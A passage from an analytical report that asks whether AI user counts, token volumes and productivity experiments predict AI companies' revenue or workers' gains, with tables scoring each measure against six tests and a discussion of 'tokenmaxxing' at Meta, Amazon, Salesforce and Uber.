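Adoption has also grown much more slowly than revenue. On the original Census question, the rate rose less than threefold, from just under 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew more than twelvefold over 2024 and 2025. Most of that growth must have come from consumers, foreign customers and increased spending by firms each year, none of which an adoption rate measures.

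### Value that users do not pay for

User counts may be a better guide to consumer surplus, since free users benefit from a product too. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier.

The method comes from online choice experiments by economists including Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson. They ask people whether they would give up generative AI for a month in return for a certain payment, and vary the amount from person to person. The share who accept at each price shows how much the product is worth to different users. The researchers then multiply the average by the number of users and by twelve months. For 2024 they arrived at an average of $98 a month for 82 million American adults:

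$98 × 82 million × 12 ≈ $96 billion a year

They put users' gains at $97 billion, around 14 times the roughly $7 billion they estimated that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google took in from American sales of generative AI that year.

The number of users, paying or not, is a direct input to this calculation, so a count of American users would predict surplus well as long as average value per user stayed the same.

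However, the average value per user may change. The AI Index reports that the median value per user tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the total rose by 54%. Unless the number of users fell, the average rose by no more than 54%, so value must have grown much faster for typical users than for those who already valued AI most. User counts don't measure this change. Worldwide counts are also a poor guide to American surplus because much of the growth in users is abroad.

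People tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so surplus estimates are higher when experiments ask about giving up AI than when they ask about buying it. The experiments also ask about losing all generative AI. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini, so the surplus from any one company's product is smaller, and adding up separate estimates for each product would not give the total. There are still too few yearly estimates to test whether user counts predict the next one.

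### The six tests applied to user and customer counts

The results below are for forecasts of sellers' revenue. The customer measures come almost entirely from one company during a year of exceptional growth.

| Test | Free user counts | Measures of paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improves on past revenue | Unproven. OpenAI's highest count came just before two months of flat revenue | Mixed. Anthropic's run rate beat the revenue trend in one quarter and lost to it in another |
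| 2. Works on new data | Unproven | Unproven |
| 3. Close to payment | Fail. About one ChatGPT user in 18 had a subscription | Pass, though most of the revenue has no long-term commitment behind it |
| 4. Stable and checkable | Fail. Companies count their own users, some by the week and some by the month | Mixed. The run-rate formula has held since May, but the definition of a large customer changed |
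| 5. Keeps its meaning under reward | Doubtful. A company can raise the count by giving more away | Better. Customers have to pay, though sales through cloud marketplaces and to rule-breakers add to the totals |
| 6. Survives changed conditions | Fail. OpenAI's revenue per user rose about 1.6 times in a year | Doubtful. Retention has to fall sharply as growth slows |

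## Do token volumes track revenue or useful work?

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, usually per token, so token counts should follow revenue more closely than user counts do. Token counts also look like a measure of work, because a model has to process tokens to write a report or fix a program. In early 2026, several large companies ranked or tracked their staff by token use.

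### Tokens and prices

A seller's revenue from tokens is the product of two numbers:

revenue = billed tokens × average price per token

Suppose a company sells 1 trillion tokens a month at an average of $2 per million and earns $2 million. A year later it sells 4 trillion a month at $1 per million and earns $4 million. Its token volume has quadrupled but its revenue has only doubled. At $0.50 per million, revenue would not have grown, and at $0.20 it would have fallen by 60%.

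The average price per token can change even if the provider doesn't change its prices. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of token that providers charge for at different rates: text the model reads, text it writes (including reasoning the customer may never see), text it stores, and stored text it reads again at a discount. A customer who uses more discounted text raises the token count and lowers the average price.

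Re-read text can easily make up most of the token count. An AI agent works in steps, and its software usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each one. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent that takes 50 steps reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, the reading costs $12.75, or $1.73 if re-read text is stored and billed at a tenth of that price. The same pattern appears in practice. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), a study of engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, found that the median call to a coding agent sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as came back.

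Wasted work also adds tokens. Agarwal and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which agents opened the same files repeatedly, got stuck in retry loops and kept writing after they had a correct solution. Sellers charge for these tokens too, so the waste adds to revenue as long as buyers accept it. Cutting tokens doesn't always lower the bill. In one of the experiments, removing 38% of the text that software tools returned to an agent raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to recover what was missing.

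### Google's traffic and Google Cloud's revenue

A developer's use of its own models adds tokens but no sales, so it matters whose tokens a company counts. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) gave a figure for tokens processed "via direct API use by our customers". (An API is the connection through which other companies' software calls a model.) Three months later, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) gave a total for "our model APIs" without mentioning customers. He did not say on either call whether the count included discounted re-reading.

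| Quarter of 2026 | Tokens per minute | Rise on the previous quarter | Google Cloud's revenue growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Over 16 billion | 60% | 63% |
| Second | About 22 billion | 38% | 82% |
| Third | Nearly 32 billion | 40% | 103% |

Tokens roughly doubled between the first and third quarters, while Cloud's revenue rose by about half, from just over $20 billion to the $30.7 billion reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

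Tokens grew about 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter. If revenue from tokens had only doubled, as Cloud's total did, the average price would have fallen by about 56%. But *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that existing customers of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses, more than quadrupled their spending over the same year. If they were typical, the average price fell by no more than about 12%. The published figures don't show which estimate is closer.

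Cloud also sells much besides model access. It has 18 product lines that each bring in more than $1 billion a year, and its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, called sales of complete systems built on Google's AI chips "a meaningful contributor" to growth. The tokens' direct share of revenue could be small. As a rough calculation, Google's APIs would process about 4.2 quadrillion tokens in a quarter at 32 billion a minute. At $0.23 per million, the average price of open models on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2025, those tokens would bring in about $1 billion, or 3% of Cloud's revenue. At $1.86, the average for closed models, they would bring in $7.9 billion, or 26%.

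Token use may also lead to revenue beyond the price of the tokens. Kurian said that customers who build agents also buy computing power to run them, storage for their memories and databases for their information. Token counts might therefore help forecast Google Cloud's total revenue, even if the tokens sold for very little. But tokens and these other sales could also rise together because demand for AI is growing or because Google has more chips available. Pichai said in July that Google was still short of supply, so part of the rise in tokens reflects how fast it can add computing capacity.

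The closest figure to the missing one came in April, when Pichai announced that revenue from products built on Google's generative models had grown nearly 800% in a year. He gave no dollar amount and did not update the figure in July, though he did report that the number of Cloud customers that had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in twelve months had risen from 330 to nearly 500. Like Anthropic's count of large customers, this count rises when existing customers grow past the threshold. It also rises when agents re-read more text, whether or not the customers spend more.

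### Which models and tasks use the tokens

Revenue depends on which models customers choose as well as how many tokens they use. Zhu found that average list prices rose only slightly between early 2025 and mid-2026, which would suggest that tokens are a fairly good guide to revenue if customers kept choosing the same mix of models.

The fall in closed models' share of OpenRouter's tokens, from about 80% in mid-2025 to 23% in July 2026, shows how much that choice matters. At the 2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, the shift would have cut the average price by 60%, from about $1.53 to $0.61, with no change in any model's price. OpenRouter would then have had to process 2.5 times as many tokens for customers' spending to stay level. The calculation is rough because prices have changed since 2025 and the two shares don't cover exactly the same models.

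Token volume and revenue can also move separately within a single company. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes a travel technology company with 1,500 employees that spends a little under $10 million a year on AI. The company switched its default from Claude Opus to the cheaper Claude Sonnet but let staff choose Opus. The switch reduces Anthropic's revenue from the company, even though the company's token count might not change.

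Token volumes also depend on the task. Huang and colleagues estimate that coding, which is also the largest use on OpenRouter, supplies over 70% of the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Coding agents re-read a lot of text as they work through many steps, so a shift towards programming raises token counts considerably. New models can raise them too. At JetBrains, a newly released model accounted for 45% of all tokens within two weeks, and engineers used about 45% more tokens in weeks on that model than in other weeks with the same number of code changes. An analyst who saw only the total could mistake the effect of a model release for a surge in demand.

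### Companies that ranked staff by tokens

Engineers use the word "tokenmaxxing" for using as many tokens as possible, which people often do because an employer is tracking their usage. Gergely describes the best-known case in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. A Meta employee built an internal dashboard that added up the tokens used by more than 85,000 colleagues and listed the top 250, with titles such as "Token Legend". The staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, about 700 million each on average. The heaviest user used roughly 280 billion, about 400 times the average, according to Huang and colleagues.

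Estimates of what this cost Meta differ ninefold. Gergely calculates $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or $15 per million tokens, but thinks discounts could reduce the bill to somewhere above $100 million, or about $1.70 per million. Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, which comes to about $350 million a month for 85,000 people. These estimates use similar token counts, so they differ almost entirely because they assume different prices. The highest estimate is hard to believe if most of Meta's tokens were text that the model was re-reading at a discounted rate.

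Some of the token use was padding. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that colleagues ran agents that achieved little or nothing, and that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work. Some also blamed careless AI-written code for outages. An engineer at Microsoft, which had a similar ranking, admitted asking an AI questions that the documentation would have answered faster and generating prototypes only to throw them away. The engineer did not want to win but feared seeming to use too little AI.

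The business software company Salesforce set minimum monthly spending of $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. It also let employees see what their colleagues spent, and many aimed to spend slightly more than average. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year, even if no one did more work.

Amazon employees also ran an in-house AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a ranking, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2026). Amazon had said the statistics would not affect performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech has a tokenmaxxing habit*.

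### Why companies pulled back

Meta took its dashboard down in April, soon after The Information reported on it. Amazon closed its ranking, KiroRank, on 29 May. Amazon senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", as quoted in HR Brew's *Amazon cautions employees against tokenmaxxing as companies grapple with growing AI costs*. Amazon replaced the token count with "normalized deployments", which the Miami Herald describes as a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. Shipped code is much closer to finished work than tokens are, but an engineer could still raise the number by shipping one change in several pieces, unless the normalisation prevents it.

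Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and shipped features "is not there yet". To control costs, the company then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. Microsoft also introduced limits, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'* calls it one of the last major companies to do so.

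Token records still have some uses. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, argues that ranking developers by token use can push reluctant ones to try AI and identify heavy users who might teach others. He still thinks the rankings do more harm than good, partly because some developers reportedly hid their best methods from colleagues they were competing with. The e-commerce company Shopify seems to have avoided the worst of these harms. It renamed its ranking a "usage dashboard", cut off spending that spiked within a day until the employee confirmed it was deliberate, and had its head of engineering ask the top spenders what they were building. He learned more from looking at whose tokens were most expensive than at who used the most, since developers with expensive tokens tended to be doing in-depth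 work.

Salesforce proposed replacing the token count with "agentic work units", which are meant to measure the work that AI agents complete, according to Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"*. It did so even though it had set minimum spending targets for its own staff. Singapore Airlines uses the units to track how long agents take to resolve customer service problems. Salesforce reported 2.4 billion units across its platform and triple-digit yearly growth.

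The formula's output is unique to each customer, so the total of 2.4 billion units may add together unlike things. Salesforce also designs the formula, decides what counts as a unit and sells the agents, and Axios warns that without outside auditing the units could become another vanity metric. The units would be more convincing as a measure of value if a customer could show that a rise in its units came before lower costs or higher sales.

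Xu and colleagues propose rewarding the number of independently checked results per dollar instead. They tested the idea in a simulation where language models played employees supervising a coding agent. They told some employees to keep asking for more work and others to get a correct result cheaply. On a benchmark of software repairs, both groups solved about the same share of tasks (48.8% and 48.2%), but the second group used 9,400 tokens per task, compared with 21,100 for the first.

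The extra tokens did help on the hardest repairs, where the persistent group solved 39.8% and the frugal group 25.0%. Judging by results per dollar can therefore favor stopping too soon. In a hypothetical set of 100 hard repairs, a frugal team completes 25 for $100 and a persistent team completes 40 for $225. The frugal team gets more results per dollar, but if each repair is worth $50 to the company, the persistent team leaves it $1,775 better off and the frugal team only $1,150.

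### Was the padding widespread?

Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, spoke to more than 50 business customers and concluded that the stories about Meta and Uber gave an exaggerated picture of the market. They blamed poor incentives and lax oversight at those two companies, and did not find the same problems elsewhere. Most of the companies they spoke to capped AI spending, with limits ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month per employee, and at many of them most employees spent far less than the cap.

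Caps can distort token counts in the other direction, by making a company's metered count lower than its real use of AI. Some employees drafted their ideas in Microsoft's standard Copilot chatbot, which their employer's subscription covered without limit, before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The interviews are useful evidence but not a random sample. The team found some of the customers at an AI conference. SemiAnalysis also sells investors a forecasting model of this market, and companies may be reluctant to admit that their staff pad their usage.

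Tom's Hardware questions how reliable the demand figures behind data-centre spending are if much AI use is for show. Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta accounts for 3% to 5% of Anthropic's revenue, so if half of Meta's use had been padding, it would have made up roughly 1.5% to 2.5% of that revenue. The effect would be larger if many other heavy users did the same, because spending is concentrated among them. Among customers of the card provider Ramp, companies at the 99th percentile spent almost $90,000 a year per employee on AI, while the median company spent $136.

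Their forecast has held up less well than their account of padding. At the end of June they saw no material risk to AI budgets in the second half of the year, and expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's API sales to keep adding revenue at the same monthly rate. Anthropic's total run rate rose by roughly $35 billion between early April and July, but by only about $6 billion between July and early October, and OpenAI's then went flat. The slowdown may have had causes other than budgets, such as that summer's complaints about Claude models and Anthropic's price cuts.

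### Tokens and the output of engineers

Few researchers have measured tokens and output for the same people. Agarwal and colleagues did so for 404 JetBrains engineers over five weeks in summer 2026. The company's systems recorded the tokens used in every call to a coding agent, and the researchers measured output by counting commits, which are saved batches of code changes. They compared different weeks for the same engineer, so differences between people in role, skill or habit could not explain the result. JetBrains had set no spending target, so its engineers had less reason than Meta's staff to inflate their usage.

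A week with twice an engineer's usual tokens had about 10% more commits. The relation has this form:

change in commits = (change in tokens)^0.13

If the same relationship between token use and commits held at a company that pushed its engineers to use ten times as many tokens, commits would rise by about 35% and tokens per commit would rise more than sevenfold. The margin of error is wide, from 7% to 109% more commits. The engineers in the data also chose how much to use AI, so the figures don't show what a company would achieve by setting a target for token use.

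Other data give broadly similar results. Agarwal and colleagues converted earlier findings to the same scale, including figures from Jellyfish, a company that sells software analytics:

| Comparison | Extra output with ten times the spending on tokens |
|---|---|
| JetBrains, same engineer in different weeks | About 35% |
| JetBrains, different engineers | About 30% |
| Jellyfish, light and heavy users | About 40% |
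| A company that ordered its staff to double their output | At most 76% |
| Other vendors' data, from a press summary | About 100% |

Engineers who commit equally often can use very different numbers of tokens. Agarwal and colleagues sorted weeks of individual engineers' work into five groups by number of commits. Depending on the group, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th percentile. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between people, so ranking these engineers by tokens would mainly identify those who like working with agents.

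Some software analytics firms divide output by token spending and call the result a return on investment. One of them reported that this ratio fell by about 70% during 2026, but the drop does not necessarily mean that more tokens were wasted. Under the JetBrains relation, a company that quadrupled its spending would get about 20% more output, so its output per dollar would fall by 70%.

Commits leave out much of engineers' work, which probably explains part of the weak relation. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to about two fifths of the tokens were unrelated to the week's commits. In an anonymous company survey, technical staff had used coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of their assessments, often to analyse data, brainstorm or research a topic. They reported saving a median of ten hours in the previous week. When asked what value the week's work had produced, 59%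 chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value".

The survey does not show that heavier users gained more, because it was anonymous and the researchers couldn't match the hours people said they saved with the tokens they used. Some of the time saved was also offset by extra work for colleagues. More than half of the staff who answered had handled a colleague's material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week.

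JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so its engineers may use agents more than most engineers do, and with more skill. Some of the recorded use may also have been testing. A company with different work could find a stronger relation. Agarwal and colleagues suggest recording which task each agent session served, so that a company could compare tokens with the outcome of that task instead of with a weekly total.

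### The six tests applied to token volumes

| Test | Tokens as a forecast of sellers' revenue | Tokens as a measure of buyers' gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improves on past revenue or output | Unproven. Google's tokens and Cloud revenue both rose, but Google doesn't publish revenue from tokens | Weak. At JetBrains, twice the tokens went with about 10% more commits, mostly on the same day, so tokens gave little advance notice |
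| 2. Works on new data | Unproven | Unproven. The best study covers one company for five weeks |
| 3. Close to payment or finished work | Pass for billed tokens, fail for a company's own use of its models | Fail. Tokens measure what goes into the work, and failed attempts count too |
| 4. Stable and checkable | Mixed. Customers can check their bills, but Google's description of its count changed between quarters | Mixed. Employers can meter tokens exactly, but a new model raised the count for the same number of commits |
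| 5. Keeps its meaning under reward | Mixed. Padded use is real revenue until the buyer sets a cap, as Uber and Microsoft did | Fail. Staff at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon padded their use |
| 6. Survives changed conditions | Fail without price data. The move to open models on OpenRouter could have cut the average price by 60% | Doubtful. Output rises much more slowly than tokens, so the gain per token shrinks as use grows |

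## Does a better model make workers more productive?

Task-level experiments measure the output of AI-assisted work, whereas token counts measure its input. Most compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can show that AI helps but not that a more capable model helps more. A few recent studies gave people models of different strength. Their results range from a 1.8-fold speed-up on one programming task to no detectable gain in finished code.

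### Thirteen models in one experiment

The most direct test covers office work. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online research platform Prolific. Applicants had to earn more than $40,000 a year and have at least a year's experience in their field, and about 90% failed the screening. Merali then randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI.

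Each person did one of three tasks from their own profession. One manager, for example, had to correct a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Professionals with more than five years' experience graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for a grade of 2 or more, and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

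Merali related the time each person took to the release date of their model:

time = baseline × e^(−0.0069 × *m*)

Here *m* is the number of months between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and the model's release. By this estimate, a model released a year later cuts task time by about 8% (95% interval: about 0.5% to 15%), or two minutes on a 25-minute task.

The estimate also mixes the effect of having AI with the effect of having a newer model, because Merali counted workers without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022. Suppose a third of the workers have no AI and take 25 minutes, while the rest take 22 minutes whether their model came out 10, 20 or 30 months after that date. The newer models are no better than the older ones in this example, but the fitted line still shows task time falling by 1.2 minutes a year, or about 5%.

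Comparing only AI users avoids this problem. Among their 316 submissions, ten times as much training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) was associated with about 6% less time. But the interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more, so bigger models may have saved no time. Merali's finding that 56% of the yearly gain came from more compute and 44% from better methods depends on this imprecise estimate.

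### Why earnings rose much more than time fell

Merali's largest figures come from comparing all the AI users with the control group. Earnings per minute were 81% higher with AI, or 146% higher with bonuses included. But among submissions good enough for payment, workers without AI took 1,600 seconds on average and those with AI took only 101 seconds less, a 6% difference that isn't statistically significant.

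The choice of baseline explains part of the gap. The 81% is a gain of $0.56 a minute divided by $0.69, the regression's baseline for one task in one profession. Workers without AI averaged $0.98 a minute across all tasks. The simple difference between workers with and without AI was $0.49, or 50%.

Averaging workers' earnings per minute explains much of the rest. Suppose two workers each earn $15, one in 10 minutes and the other in 50. They earn $1.50 and $0.30 a minute, an average of $0.90. If AI halves the faster worker's time and does nothing for the slower one, the average rises 83%, to $1.65. But their combined working time falls only from 60 minutes to 55, so an employer who paid both the same hourly wage would save 8%.

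Merali starts from the 81%, adds five years of 8% time savings, and projects that AI will raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. Starting from 50% would lower the projection to about 14%.

### Analytical tasks and tasks that need tools

Merali separated analytical tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test, from tasks that need other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. As before, "n.s." means not significant.

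| | Analytical tasks | Tasks that need tools |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings per minute with any AI, including bonuses | $1.58 | $0.34 (n.s.) |
| Time saved per year of model progress | 10.7% | 4.8% (n.s.) |
| The same, after adjusting for workers' backgrounds | About 10% | About 10% (n.s.) |

AI clearly helped more with analytical tasks, but the evidence that newer models widened this advantage is weak. The yearly savings are almost equal across task types after Merali adjusts for factors such as experience and familiarity with AI.

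The workers also had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so they had to carry out the steps in the spreadsheet or email program themselves. Models that operate software directly might save much more time on the same tasks, so the second column of the table is probably a poor guide to agents on sale in late 2026.

### Better answers that workers did not use

Merali also had models do the analytical tasks alone. The models' grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute. The best models averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI.

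People working with a model averaged grades of about 4.3 whether the model was weak or strong, even though stronger models scored higher on their own. Workers with the weakest models improved on answers that would have scored about 3.5, while those with the strongest models handed in worse answers than the model would have produced alone. Merali concludes that people can improve answers that are only slightly better than their own, but lower excellent ones towards their own standard.

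The payment rules may also have contributed. A grade of 7 paid no more than a grade of 5, so workers had no financial reason to aim above a 5. Merali also refused to pay for the lowest-graded submissions, which often showed signs of being automated, so some workers may have rewritten good AI text to make it look like their own.

Whatever the cause, a benchmark that grades models working alone, such as GDPval, would have predicted much better work from the strongest models than from the weakest, but an employer whose staff behaved like these workers would have seen no improvement in quality.

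In translation, by contrast, better models did improve quality. In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, again with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in training compute cut their time by 12.3% and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. The time saving was 21.1% for translators who had been slow on an unaided test text and 4.9% for those who had been fast.

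A forecaster couldn't apply the translators' gain to consultants, because the time saving per tenfold increase in compute was about twice as large for translation as for consulting. The average gain also depends on how many of the workers are beginners.

### Developers who felt faster

METR's time horizons measure models working alone, but METR has also run trials of skilled people using AI on their own projects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 246 tasks done by 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

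The table shows the results for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The margin of error on the measured figure runs from 102 to 139 minutes. The sixteen developers were not typical programmers, because they were experts working on code they knew very well. A newcomer to the same project might have gained from AI. But their expertise doesn't as easily explain why they misjudged their own speed. They had just done the work, yet their estimate was off by 39 percentage points and in the wrong direction.

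People also give misleading answers because they are thinking of different quantities. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

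Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she spends four hours building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 40 by hand, and the other 36 on her usual work. Without AI, the same output would have taken 76 hours, so she could truthfully report working 1.9 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more to her project than four hours of her usual work, AI hasn't increased the value of her week.

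METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and judged that both had exaggerated. The sample is also self-selected, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

### What changed in METR's second trial

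In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

Both estimates point towards a speed-up, whereas the first trial found a slowdown. But METR describes its new data as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

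If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on three and makes no difference on the other seven, the true saving is 15%. But if the developer submits only those seven to the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR thinks its figures probably understate the real gain because of this kind of selection.

Coding agents also made it hard for developers to record how long each task took, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. A trial that assigns one task at a time can't measure what someone gains by running several agents at once. METR planned to run shorter, more intensive experiments and to choose the tasks itself, so that developers couldn't hold back the ones best suited to AI.

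### Two direct comparisons of better and worse models

METR piloted the second of these designs in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

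The pilot covers one task, which is unusually easy to measure because everyone can keep improving a script and the score comes from a clock. Most paid work can't be scored this way.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied what happened to developers' work on ordinary projects when they lost access to a better model. A US export control directive shut off Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. The government chose the dates, so developers could not time the switch to suit their work.

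Hua tracked pull requests on the public site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and someone has to merge it before it becomes part of the project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually labels its work with the name of the model it used, so Hua could identify 297 Fable 5 users and compare them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

When developers lost access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests that named it fell from 82% to under 1%, and it recovered only to 27% after access returned. The share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, which includes no change. One of Hua's many alternative calculations gave a statistically significant gain of 3.6 points.

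In five ordinary upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families, merge rates fell by an average of 0.9 percentage points after developers switched to the newer model, but the drop wasn't significant either. Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

These are the best available data on whether a higher coding score leads to more finished work, but merge rates had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, the people who later used it were already merging 93% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore seldom means that a customer or colleague judged the work good enough.

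Counting pull requests has a different weakness in that it can miss some productivity gains. A developer with a better model might attempt a larger change, or finish the same change an hour sooner and stop work for the day, without changing the count. The weekly figure also does not rule out a gain of up to 10%, which would be worth a lot to a software company.

Hua's results and METR's pilot are therefore compatible. A better model can speed up work on a hard, well-defined problem while barely changing how many code changes developers complete. More of the gain may be lost between writing code and finishing a product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

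### Time saved, estimated from conversations

AI companies hold records of millions of tasks, and using them would cost far less than running a trial. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers 100,000 chats. Claude read each one and estimated how long the task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI saved about 80% of the time.

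Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the time needed for 1,000 software tasks with recorded working times. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though Claude had seen only each task's title and description. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

The main weakness is that a chat doesn't include the work people do after they close it. An 80% saving on a 90-minute task leaves 18 minutes. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking and fixing the answer, the task takes 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%. Anthropic acknowledges this and notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, with results ranging from a 56% saving to a slowdown.

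The conversations also include only tasks that people chose to give to Claude. METR (2026) shows how much this can matter. It studied 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff, and an AI judge estimated that the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit. In one check, staff would not have done about half of the work without AI.

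Time spent on other work lowers the gain further. In METR's example, a researcher who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 2.5 times as much in the day. Several staff members estimated their own savings, and all gave lower figures than the judge. Epoch AI, which used AI judges in a similar way, also calls its result an upper limit, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

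### Why the results age quickly

In the best-known experiments, which date from 2023, customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more issues an hour, and professionals with ChatGPT finished writing tasks in about 40% less time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot took 56% less time.

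The percentages aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Someone who takes 40% less time per task can do 67% more in an hour, while resolving 14% more issues per hour means spending about 12% less time on each one.

The models behind these figures are now several generations old. In the translation paper, Merali estimated that replacing them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, would raise the 14% to about 26% and the 40% to about 55%. The calculation assumes that better models improve other work in the same proportion as translation, which the consulting experiment gives reason to doubt.

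Researchers also need months to recruit people, run a trial and analyse the results, and by then many customers have moved on to newer models. Becker and colleagues tested tools from early 2025, and METR's next trial, only months later, suggested the opposite effect.

The experiments have not yet shown a stable relation between capability and time saved. If they did, an analyst could use it to estimate how much time each new model would save, without running another trial.

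### The six tests applied to task-level studies

The results below are for forecasts of buyers' productivity.

| Test | Measured in experiments | Reported by users or estimated from logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Improves on past output | Unproven. None of these studies uses measured savings to forecast an employer's later output | Doubtful. METR's developers believed they had saved 20% when they had lost 19% |
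| 2. Works on new data | Mixed. Ten times the compute saved translators 12% of their time but consultants, analysts and managers an uncertain 6% | Unproven. METR checked its AI judge against only 34 human estimates |
| 3. Close to finished work | Partial pass. The tasks resemble paid work, but merged code and saved minutes may never become a sale | Fail. Chat records leave out the checking and correction that follow |
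| 4. Stable and checkable | Mixed. Researchers publish their methods, but Merali's 81% gain falls to 50% with a different baseline | Doubtful. The same workers reported three times the speed and at most twice the value |
| 5. Keeps its meaning under reward | Better. Chance usually decides who gets which model, though developers could easily inflate a count of pull requests | Doubtful. Sellers of AI produce some of the estimates, and staff may exaggerate if managers want to hear of savings |
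| 6. Survives changed conditions | Doubtful. Trials age within months, and developers increasingly refuse to work without AI | Doubtful. As AI makes tasks cheaper, people do more that they would otherwise have skipped |

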